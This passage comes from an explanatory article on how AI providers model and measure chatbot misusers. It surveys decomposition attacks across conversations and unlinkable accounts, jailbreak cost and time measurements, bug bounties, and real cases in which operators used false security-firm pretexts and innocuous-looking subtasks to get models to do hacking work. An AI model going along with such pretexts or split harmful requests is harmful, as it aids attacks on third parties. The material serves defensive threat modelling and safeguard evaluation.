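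*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) found that splitting harmful questions into parts helps an attacker most against a model that refuses well. GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the paper's harmful biology questions when asked directly, and 18.7% with the best of four jailbreaks. An attacker who split each question and had a weak model combine the answers got 50.6% right.

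Detecting misuse spread across conversations requires a memory that covers all of a user's conversations. A simple version keeps the user's latest messages, but an attacker can push the incriminating ones out by asking many harmless questions. Brown and colleagues instead keep the 30 most suspicious messages from the user's whole history and have a language model judge them together. They measure detection by AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. With a 70-billion-parameter judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single messages to 0.86 with the memory. Mixing in harmless questions still raised the false-positive rate considerably.

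Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, records what each user has obtained across conversations. Experts list the components of each kind of attack in advance. After each conversation, a language model marks which components the chatbot's replies supplied, and the system adds them to the user's permanent inventory. Magnet flags a user whose inventory contains enough components of one attack. Repeated or harmless conversations add nothing to the inventory, so an attacker can't use them to hide the other conversations. Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a detector that judged each conversation alone. It can't detect an attack whose components nobody has listed.

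The base-rate problem applies here too. Magnet's reported scores imply that about 95% of the cases it flagged were attacks. If half of the test cases were attacks, it flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. At that rate, with one hostile user in 1,000, only about 2% of the people it flagged would be hostile. Everyday users might trigger it less often, since the harmless test cases included failed attacks. But because the inventory never shrinks, innocent people have more time to fill it. A web developer, for example, may well ask for a login form one month and email-sending code the next.

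### Tasks split across accounts

Both memories assume that the provider knows which conversations belong to the same person. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask what remains possible if an attacker can open accounts that the provider can't connect. Suppose three accounts each request one part of a harmful program. The provider's records would be identical whether the accounts belonged to one attacker or to three unrelated programmers. Better analysis of those records can't distinguish the two cases, because an attacker would combine the answers on their own computer.

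The defender can still block some parts for everyone, but this also denies requests from ordinary users, and Sun and colleagues calculate how many. Their test set has 91 harmful programming tasks that need 365 parts in total. Suppose one ordinary user also asks for each part, and nothing distinguishes those requests from the attacker's. Stopping every task means blocking one part of each, which denies 91 of the 365 ordinary requests, or about 25%. A provider that will deny only 1% of ordinary requests can block those parts only about 4% of the time, so attacks succeed at least 96% of the time even if the attacker never retries.

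If ordinary users keep returning to recognizable accounts while attackers always arrive with new ones, the provider can withhold sensitive parts from new accounts with little effect on regular users, although genuine newcomers will be denied them too. This advantage disappears once attackers can retry and learn. An attacker who learned only from whether each request got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one with a fixed approach. Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, allowing each to deny at most 1% of ordinary requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded a limit.

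### What memory costs in privacy

Given these results, the remedy is to link accounts more reliably. Isak and Dressman suggest using payment details, device fingerprints and IP addresses. Brown and colleagues point to the identity checks that banks must make, and note that opening and rotating accounts takes effort and may itself look unusual. Sun and colleagues observe that strong identity checks reduce privacy and access. Someone who lacks the right documents, or has a good reason to stay anonymous, might lose the service.

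The memory is also sensitive. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes a defense that searches past queries for ones with the same hidden goal, and acknowledges that the provider would have to keep and search private histories. Doing so raises questions about consent, how long to keep the data, who may read it and who audits the searches. The paper presents its method as a tool for monitoring and triage, not a complete defense.

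Designs differ in how much user data they need to keep. Brown and colleagues' memory holds up to 30 of a user's most suspicious messages, which for an ordinary person may well be questions about illness, drugs or the law. Magnet could in principle delete the text and keep only the list of components. That would reveal much less, but a flagged user would have no transcript to show that the login form was for a bakery. Either way, the provider has to keep records on all 1,000 users to find the one hostile user, who has the strongest reason to open another account.

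## Checking the assumptions against observed attackers

The budgets of the three example users were guesses. An analyst can replace some of them with measurements, because governments, companies and researchers pay people to attack chatbots, then record how long the attacks take or what they cost. Providers also publish accounts of misuse they have caught. Each kind of evidence covers a particular kind of attacker, who may not be the one in the threat model.

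### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and over seven hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Answers obtained with these jailbreaks are nearly as accurate as those from a similar model with no safeguards.

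The two times cover different kinds of work. On the earlier model, the expert used a vulnerability that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time spent discovering it. The later model required a new jailbreak, so seven hours is a reasonable budget for a skilled person who has to develop one, but far too high for someone who can copy a published one. The institute expects that a novice would need much longer to develop a similar attack.

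Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, calls the time needed to break a model a "pretty rough metric". In his conference talk *State of Jailbreaks*, he says one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. That 30-fold gap is nearly as large as the one between the two models released six months apart, an improvement Davies attributes to deliberate investment in safeguards. Recent models from different providers took between 30 minutes and five hours, and the institute found almost no correlation between capability and robustness. An analyst therefore needs a figure for the particular provider and type of harm, and can't assume that a more capable model is harder to break.

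The 2026 figures don't continue the steep rise. Another 40-fold increase would have put the time needed to develop a universal jailbreak at about 280 hours, but The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks for AI agents. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. These tests covered hacking, which companies have generally guarded against less heavily than biological misuse, so they don't show that biological safeguards have stopped improving.

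### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, the team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red teamer, and eliminated most of them with quick tests on a few requests. It then tried the rest on 72 harmful requests in one domain and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of those requests.

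| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak found at random | Estimated cost of finding one in a given domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

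The ranges for Grok and Gemini cover chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

FAR.AI's headline claim that Grok and Gemini were each jailbroken for under $300 uses the average cost, which is the testing bill divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The estimates in the last column are for an attacker who needs only one. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on about 100 more, and stops at the first that passes. FAR.AI also gives less weight to jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other. By this measure, jailbreaking Gemini costs more than $300 in every domain.

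The choice of measure can reverse the order of the domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the price of breaking Grok at $24 in cyber, its weakest domain. Under the more careful estimate, the price in cyber is $206, the highest of the four domains where random search succeeded. Many near-copies among the cyber jailbreaks could explain the reversal.

Attackers also need to know how to search. Someone who skipped the quick test on eight requests and fully tested every combination would pay about $6,200 to break Gemini in cyber, instead of $581. All these prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they leave out the expert labor of building it. They are better for ranking models than for estimating what a real attacker would pay. The counts may also be too low, since the automated judge missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample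 and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failures as successes. FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

### What "held" means

FAR.AI describes Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as having held. The $14,200 figure for each model is a statistical lower bound, with 95% confidence, on what an attacker using the same method would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. It is not the amount FAR.AI spent before giving up. The reasoning resembles a standard calculation for events that never occur in a sample. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations do. An attacker drawing at random would then need more than 330 tries on average.

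The bound doesn't cover other methods. FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, and the only extra turn in its tests was a fixed follow-up message. Its result therefore doesn't give a minimum budget for an adaptive multi-turn attacker.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but the UK AI Security Institute found one in six hours. At an assumed fee of $200 an hour, six hours of expert time costs $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 reports that the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing for that model, often within hours.

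The institute had advantages that an outside attacker would lack. When testing GPT-5.6, its testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the monitor's policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labeled each message. OpenAI also worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, though the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Breaking GPT-5.6 may therefore take a lot of effort by random search, little effort for experts with inside information, and an amount in between for experts without it. No one has published a figure for the last group that an analyst could copy into a threat model.

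### Newer models and a public contest

OpenAI reports that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model itself, so the low figure for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that much of that model's protection came from the filters around it. An attacker who got past those filters would have faced a much weaker defense.

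Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers more recent releases from several developers. In November 2026, jailbreak attempts seeking chemical weapons help succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. These are rates per attempt, so we can't convert them into FAR.AI's dollar prices. Gray Swan also draws its attacks from public contests, so they probably reflect more skill than the curious person with ten minutes has.

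Its latest contest is an unusually direct check on the guessed budgets. Over 12 days in November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, an average of about 1,260 per person. That is close to the 1,000 target calls assumed for the persistent person with a weekend, although the contest offers prizes, and a few very active participants could account for much of the average.

Skill seems to matter more than the number of messages. About 2.8% of attempts succeeded, and only 1,179 participants (26%) succeeded at least once. If every message had the same 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 11 would have roughly a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. So either most participants gave up after a handful of messages, or the successful ones were far more skilled than the rest. The average success rate describes neither the successful participants nor the rest. The choice of model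 also matters, since success per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

### Bug bounties

HEAL Security, a cybersecurity news site, reports Anthropic's claim that an external bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for the flaws they report, produced no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours of testing. If people find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, finding none in 1,000 hours implies, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes more than about 330 hours on average.

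That estimate applies only to people like the participants. Ten experts working 100 hours each test a model very differently from 100 beginners working 10 hours each, though both groups total 1,000 hours. A few days after the launch, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced that he had bypassed the safeguards with several coordinated AI agents. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied this was a real jailbreak.

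Companies grade such findings themselves, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that this gives the companies a reason to understate severity. Anthropic and OpenAI also require participants in their bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to sign nondisclosure agreements, which deters some capable people. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programs, so bounties provide no comparable figures for Gemini or Grok. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a common rating system. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system would also grade a jailbreak's scope and how easily people can deploy it.

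The rules of a bounty can exclude the attacks that the analyst cares about. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes a GPT-5.5 bounty in which OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get answers to five biosafety questions. The prompt had to work in a new chat, in one desktop product, without triggering moderation. Even if nobody had won the prize, we would have learned little about attacks that build up over several turns.

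### What known offenders did

Testers and contestants are substitutes for real attackers. Reports of actual misuse describe those attackers directly, and most of the methods they used are simple.

In January 2025, Google's threat analysts reported seeing no original or persistent attempts by the hacking groups they tracked to defeat Gemini's safeguards with specially designed prompts. The groups tried basic measures and publicly available jailbreaks, without success. In Google's November 2025 report, one group got past a refusal by telling Gemini it was taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal hacking competition. The group then used the same excuse for many other requests.

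OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Most used AI to speed up methods they already had. When its models refused to write malware for one Russian-speaking group, the group asked for harmless-looking components instead.

Anthropic's November 2025 report describes the most persistent of these attackers, a group the company believes worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and broke into a few. The operators told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. The company eventually detected the group through its sustained activity and banned the accounts it identified.

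These cases suggest that a model of any realistic attacker should include false identities and split tasks, even if the attacker has little technical skill at jailbreaking. The cases are weaker evidence about how skilled future attackers will be. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

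### Who is missing from the evidence

A misuse report contains only the attackers whom a provider noticed. Suppose 100 offenders each send thousands of crude requests, and the provider catches 80 of these offenders. Another 100 use a good jailbreak to get a few answers, and the provider catches five. Crude offenders then make up 94% of the published cases but only half of all offenders. Reports can also overrepresent persistent attackers, because monitoring often depends on repetition. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI looks for repeated attempts and escalation across an account, so someone who stops after one useful answer is less likely to appear in a report.

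People who run a model on their own computers don't appear in misuse reports, and they may not need much skill. Struppek and colleagues found that low-skill attackers could bypass the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights are public, 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. An offender with access to such a model has little reason to develop a sophisticated jailbreak for a better-defended one. The crude methods in misuse reports may therefore show only that crude methods are enough for now, and the same people might try harder if every capable model became hard to break.

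The biases in professional testing partly run in the opposite direction. Testers tend to be more skilled than most offenders, often know more about the defense, and may be exempt from bans. OpenAI notes that its regular red teamers build up knowledge over several launches. These advantages make a model look easier to break than it would be for an ordinary criminal. But testers also stop when the contract ends, and they have no victim, ideology or ransom to keep them going. An attacker with a strong motive could spend months on a single request. Nobody has measured the size of these opposing biases, so an analyst can't assume that they cancel out.

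### Automated attackers

A budget measured in human hours also becomes outdated as software does more of the work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK institute's red team responds to a refusal by running a custom algorithm that sends thousands of automated questions and prompts. Sending 3,000 messages by hand, at one a minute, would take 50 hours.

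Software can also reproduce some of an expert's judgment. In FAR.AI's tests, 6.3% of random combinations of techniques were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the combinations the red teamer chose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. Knowing which techniques to combine therefore made each try about 12 times as likely to succeed against Grok and 26 times as likely against Gemini. An attacker now has to acquire that knowledge or hire someone who has it. If an AI agent learned to make similar choices, every user could have access to that knowledge for the price of running the agent. Attack agents that store lessons from earlier conversations are a step in that direction.

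Suppose a jailbreak takes seven hours of expert work at $200 an hour, or $1,400. If an agent can do 90% of the work for $20 in computing costs, the expert needs only 42 minutes and the total falls to $160. In a 16-hour weekend, the expert could develop 22 such jailbreaks instead of two. An analyst who correctly estimates the attacker's available hours but still assumes seven hours per jailbreak will underestimate the attacker.

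Defenders can use the same tools. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best one barely affected the model's ability. When the safeguards were not blocking anything, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking test with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and on none after OpenAI's fixes. The UK institute's results for the same model show that OpenAI did not find or prevent every attack. Human experts still add something to automated search, which is a reason to state the attacker's human hours and computing budget separately and to date both.

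### When to revise the threat model

An analyst should revise the threat model after any of these findings:

- Someone breaks the system with less effort than the modeled attacker can afford, and with no more access or knowledge.
- A public jailbreak works on the current version, so a budget in expert hours no longer describes unskilled users.
- An automated tool finds a universal jailbreak with little human help. Budgets in working hours then need converting into target calls and computing costs.
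- An investigation uncovers an offender who used moves that the threat model leaves out, such as a second provider or a network of accounts.
- Offenders who used to give up after a refusal start returning with new methods.
- The provider changes the model, its filters, its rules for banning accounts or the kind of access it sells. Earlier measurements then describe a different system.

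## Choosing between a worst-case and a realistic attacker

Measurements of real attackers can correct a threat model, but a provider still has to decide which attacker to plan for. Worst-case and realistic-attacker analyses can reach opposite verdicts on the same chatbot. Suppose each of 2,000 attackers has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer. Any one of them will almost certainly fail. But if their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

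$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 0.86$

Whether an 86% chance is acceptable depends on how much harm one success can do and whether other people can copy it.

### The case for planning for the worst

Under a worst-case guarantee, no permitted sequence of messages leads to a failure, so the provider doesn't need to know how skilled or patient the users are.

However, the analyst still has to guess when deciding which messages to permit. Narrowing the set assumes that people won't send the excluded messages, and the proof depends on that assumption. Leaving the set wide has drawbacks too. Bajcsy and Fisac note that rigidly pessimistic assumptions often make robots overcautious even in ordinary interactions. For chatbots, the certified bounds available so far cover only small edits and are too weak to use.

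Attackers also improve, so a measured success rate reflects the techniques known at the time. A worst-case guarantee would cover techniques nobody has invented yet, but most analysts who speak of the worst case have only the strongest attack their testers found, which becomes outdated just as quickly. Repeated measurement is a reasonable alternative when the harm develops slowly enough for the provider to react.

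The third argument is that people can share one success, so the average attacker's skill hardly matters. This argument is very strong for some harms and weak for others, depending on what people can pass on. A provider can patch a shared technique, but it can't take back a shared answer, such as instructions for making a weapon. When a chatbot harms a user through what it says in one conversation, there may be nothing for others to copy.

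### How researchers came to question the worst case

Machine learning researchers had a similar debate about image classifiers. Many designed defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a model err, and usually limited the attacker to tiny changes to a picture. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked who would attack a real system this way. A popular example was a criminal who subtly alters a stop sign to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the criminal could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need an undetectable change and found no compelling case.

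They also tested the leading defense for a standard dataset of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the usual rules. Their attack drew a line across the image at random and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. The defense held up against the worst attacker limited to a small set of moves, but real attackers have no reason to stay within that set. This is a criticism of the choice of moves more than of worst-case reasoning.

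Ian Goodfellow, one of the coauthors, thought it was usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. The paper illustrates this with three image classifiers, one undefended and two defended. One defended model made more mistakes than the undefended model on ordinary images but fewer under attack, so it was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The other defended model was never the best choice, however common attackers were.

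In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for sophisticated attacks in practice. In one month, a security company's phishing detector marked 9,174 web pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. The phishers had blurred or cropped logos, misspelled words and left out company names. The researchers concede that they can't rule out that some of the 100 came from a more advanced method. Their sample would also have missed any attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong, because it included only pages marked as uncertain.

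Apruzzese and colleagues also make a broader economic argument that any attacker with enough resources can succeed, so security measures can only make success more expensive. A threat model should therefore compare the attacker's costs with the attacker's benefits, and the cost of a defense with the harm it prevents. They still consider it appropriate for researchers to study attackers with perfect knowledge, but argue that companies can reasonably deal with more common threats first.

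Attackers who use simple methods may still have a large query budget. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, a 2024 review of such attacks, concludes from documented incidents that real attackers typically begin by finding a source of feedback they can query without limit. Evidence from one kind of system also may not apply to another. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues in arguing that attacks based on a model's internal calculations are impractical against network intrusion detectors, partly because outsiders can't query those detectors. By contrast, anyone can query a public chatbot, and some chatbots run on models whose weights are public.

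### Costs, payoffs and deterrence

If every system fails against an unlimited attacker, testing against one can't help a provider choose between two systems. This is a good reason to reject unlimited attackers, but an analyst can still do worst-case analysis by looking for the worst attack within a fixed budget. In the toy conversation, a user with a budget of 10 units failed and a user with 12 succeeded, although both played perfectly.

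A provider that spends its effort on implausible attacks also has less to spend on likely ones. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give a formula for this trade-off in classifiers. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth having when

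$z < A\,p$

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, so giving up one percentage point of accuracy would be too much.

The conclusion depends heavily on treating all errors as equally harmful. If an error on an attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error, the same model justifies losing up to about 48 points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that robustness can be worthwhile when attacks are much more harmful. For chatbots, over-refusal takes the place of lost accuracy, and the harm from one successful attack ranges from trivial to catastrophic. A single answer for all types of harm is therefore likely to be wrong for some of them.

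Deterrence is the most practical argument for planning around realistic attackers. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender should aim to make attacks expensive enough to deter realistic attackers, not to achieve perfect robustness. For example, a sensible attacker won't spend $1,400 to get a harmful answer that is worth $500 to them.

But that attacker might sell the jailbreak to 100 people for $20 each and make a $600 profit. Costs can also fall. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues proposed a simple model of software attacks, which Vauda's *Failure got cheap* summarizes as profit per exploit, times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. When that cost drops sharply, more targets become worth attacking. Deterrence also works poorly on attackers who want something other than money, because a provider can't easily estimate how much they value success.

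### From attacker effort to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses the idea of deterrence to estimate harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the aim of a misuse safety case is to show that the risk is tolerably low, which is a weaker claim than saying that no attack can succeed.

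In Clymer and colleagues' example, a hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant adds less than some threshold of expected harm. The modeled attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

The developer first pays skilled red teamers to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The red teamers may split requests into parts, use any number of conversations and start with the easiest requests. The developer records how many requests each red teamer has gotten answered as time passes. The developer doesn't ban anyone during the test, because repeated bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. Instead, it tells red teamers when they would have been banned and adds the time it takes to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

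The next step converts this time into a chance of causing harm. Suppose a novice with an unguarded model would make $Q$ useful requests a day, so $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another $E(r)$ days, then

$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\dfrac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\dfrac{r}{Q}\right)$

where $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ are the chances of success after $t$ days without and with safeguards. The novice makes the same progress as before but takes longer, and some novices give up first. Subject experts estimate how long people persist, described by a probability density $f_T(t)$. The expected harm per year is then

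$R = a\,D \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year and $D$ the damage per success. The assistant's contribution, called its uplift, is $R$ with the guarded assistant minus $R$ with no assistant at all.

In an invented example, there are 50 attempts a year, and half of the novices give up after 30 days and half after 100. A novice wants five answers a day, so getting 150 answers would take 30 days without safeguards. The safeguards add 70 days. A novice who lasts 100 days therefore makes only as much progress as an unhindered one makes in 30. A novice who gives up after 30 days has done only nine days' worth of unhindered work, which is too little to succeed.

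| | Chance of success, gives up after 30 days | Chance of success, gives up after 100 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 0.2% | 0.05 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 1.50 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 1% | 0.25 |

The safeguards reduce the assistant's contribution from 1.45 expected successes a year to 0.20. If each success does $100 million of damage, the expected damage the assistant adds falls from $145 million a year to $20 million. Every safeguard in this example can be broken, but they still help because they use up the time that novices are willing to spend.

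The formula can also exaggerate the benefit of safeguards. If evading them took several years, the formula would give a novice almost no chance of success, and the assistant would appear to reduce harm. But a real novice could stop using the assistant and do as well as someone without it. The analyst should therefore set the chance of success no lower than it would be without the assistant.

A shared jailbreak would reduce the evasion time to almost nothing and bring the risk back toward 1.5 successes a year. To address this, Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working after release and search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as attackers would. In their example simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. Because attempts take a long time, three months pass before the risk exceeds the threshold. The developer has promised to respond within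 one month, if necessary by restricting access to the assistant.

That simulation assumes publishing the jailbreak doesn't increase the number of attempts, which seems doubtful if news of it spreads widely. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They recommend cautious estimates where the evidence is thin, but warn that too much caution amounts to "crying wolf" and burdens companies unnecessarily. They also say the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and leave open how to handle harms that happen too fast for the developer to respond.

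### Attackers who make mistakes

Clymer and colleagues assume that novices make the same requests in the same order whether or not safeguards slow them down. Real attackers can choose between methods, and they sometimes choose badly. Researchers who study security games model such attackers with quantal response, the rule from the earlier filter example under which an attacker favors better options but sometimes picks a worse one. The probability of choosing option $i$ is

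$\Pr(i) = \dfrac{e^{\lambda u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda u_j}}$

where $u_i$ is the option's payoff to the attacker and $\lambda$ measures how reliably the attacker picks better options. With payoffs of 2 and 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the attacker chooses the better option 73% of the time and the worse one 27% of the time. With $\lambda = 3$, the attacker picks the better option 95% of the time.

The result also depends on how the analyst lists the options. With $\lambda = 1$, increasing the number of options with a payoff of 1 from one to 100 lowers the chance of choosing the best option from 73% to under 3%. If every possible chat message counted as an option, almost any attacker would look harmless. The analyst should therefore apply the model to a short list of distinct strategies, such as gradual escalation and splitting a task.

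Experiments with human subjects support modeling attackers' mistakes, but they don't always favor quantal response as the way to do it. Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012) call the model's results very promising in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*. In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues instead protect the defender without predicting the attacker's choices. Nguyen, Pita and colleagues report in *Modeling human adversary decision making in security games* that MATCH, a robust method of this kind, significantly outperformed quantal response even when researchers had plenty of data on their subjects.

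Modelers responded by changing the payoffs. In subjective-utility quantal response, the attacker weighs features such as the reward and the risk of getting caught, perhaps differently from a perfectly rational person. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) reports that this model can outperform MATCH. It also predicted people's choices significantly better than plain quantal response in the experiments in *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*. Modeling attackers' mistakes well therefore requires a good account of what they think they will gain.

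The US Coast Guard's patrol-scheduling system, PROTECT, uses quantal response. The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* reports that Boston began using it in April 2011 and New York in early 2012, followed by Los Angeles and Long Beach. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* says the Coast Guard judged the Boston deployment a success. This is good evidence that the schedules were workable, but much weaker evidence that the model described terrorists correctly, because attacks on ports are too rare to compare with its predictions.

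Fitting $\lambda$ for jailbreakers would be difficult. If an analyst knows that two attacks have payoffs of 2 and 1, and sees 15 of 20 attackers choose the better one, the best estimate of $\lambda$ is 1.1, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 2.4. That range includes both attackers who choose almost at random and attackers who choose the better attack 91% of the time.

Real data would be worse, because providers rarely know what an attacker wanted or which other attacks the person considered, and they see only the attackers they catch. The available attacks also change whenever someone publishes a technique or the provider updates a filter. Security-game researchers have the same problem, even though their opponents are less elusive. In *Beware the Soothsayer*, which deals with smuggling, Ford, Nguyen and colleagues object that earlier models of human behavior relied on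 unrealistically large training datasets.

An analyst may not need a precise value of $\lambda$, though. In the earlier example of two filters, filter B became the better choice once the attacker picked the new attack more than about 59% of the time. If the payoffs are the attacks' success rates, that happens when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.76. The analyst can try a range of values and see whether the decision changes. If it does and there isn't enough data to decide between the filters, the cautious choice is the one that does better against the worst-case attacker.

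### One decision from start to finish

The figures in this example are invented. A provider runs an assistant with a light filter. Each year, 2,000 people try to get it to write tools for fraud, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. Each person who gets the tools does $50,000 of damage. A strict filter would cut the chance of success to 0.01% but cost $2 million a year, mostly because it would refuse many legitimate requests.

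| | Light filter | Strict filter | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected successes, without sharing | 2 | 0.2 | |
| Expected harm, without sharing | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Chance of at least one success | 86% | 18% | |
| Expected harm if the first success reaches all 2,000 | $86 million | $18 million | $68 million |

If successful attackers don't share their methods, the provider should keep the light filter. Two expected successes a year may be tolerable, and spending $2 million to prevent $90,000 of harm would be wasteful. If the first successful attacker publishes the method and all 2,000 people use it, the strict filter is clearly worth its cost. The damage per person is the same in both cases, so the decision changes only because the method is shared.

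The strict filter would also no longer be justified if the provider patched a published method before about 60 people had used it. Patching wouldn't work if people shared the finished tools instead of the method, because a patch doesn't affect copies they already have.

Suppose a worst-case analyst now finds that an expert team can break either filter within a week. Both filters fail that test, so it doesn't help the provider choose between them. It does show that the provider shouldn't use either one as the main protection against a catastrophe.

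For a catastrophic harm, the provider might accept at most a 1% chance of any attacker succeeding in a year. With 2,000 attackers, each one's chance would have to be below about 1 in 200,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the provider would have to test about 600,000 simulated attackers and see no successes. No provider could hire that many people, and software attackers might not resemble the real ones. The provider would have to rely on something other than the measured success rate, such as restricting who can use the model or keeping the dangerous knowledge out of it. Clymer and colleagues mention filtering such knowledge out of the training data, but say it is an open question how well this works.

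The 86% figure assumes that attackers succeed independently, but many of them use the same techniques. In the extreme case, all 2,000 use one technique that has a 0.1% chance of working for all of them and otherwise works for none. The chance of at least one success is then only 0.1%, but the expected number of successes is still two. For contained harms, a provider that cares only about the average can ignore this difference, but one that must avoid a single very bad year has to account for it.

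### A procedure

An analyst can use these results to choose an attacker for each harm:

1. List the harms the system could cause. Rank them by the severity of one success and by how easily others could reuse the technique or the answer.
2. For each harm, set a budget, a level of knowledge and a level of adaptivity. Severe, shareable harms call for the worst attack within generous limits. For contained harms, estimate the expected number of successes among realistic attackers.
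3. Test against an attacker one level above the planned one.
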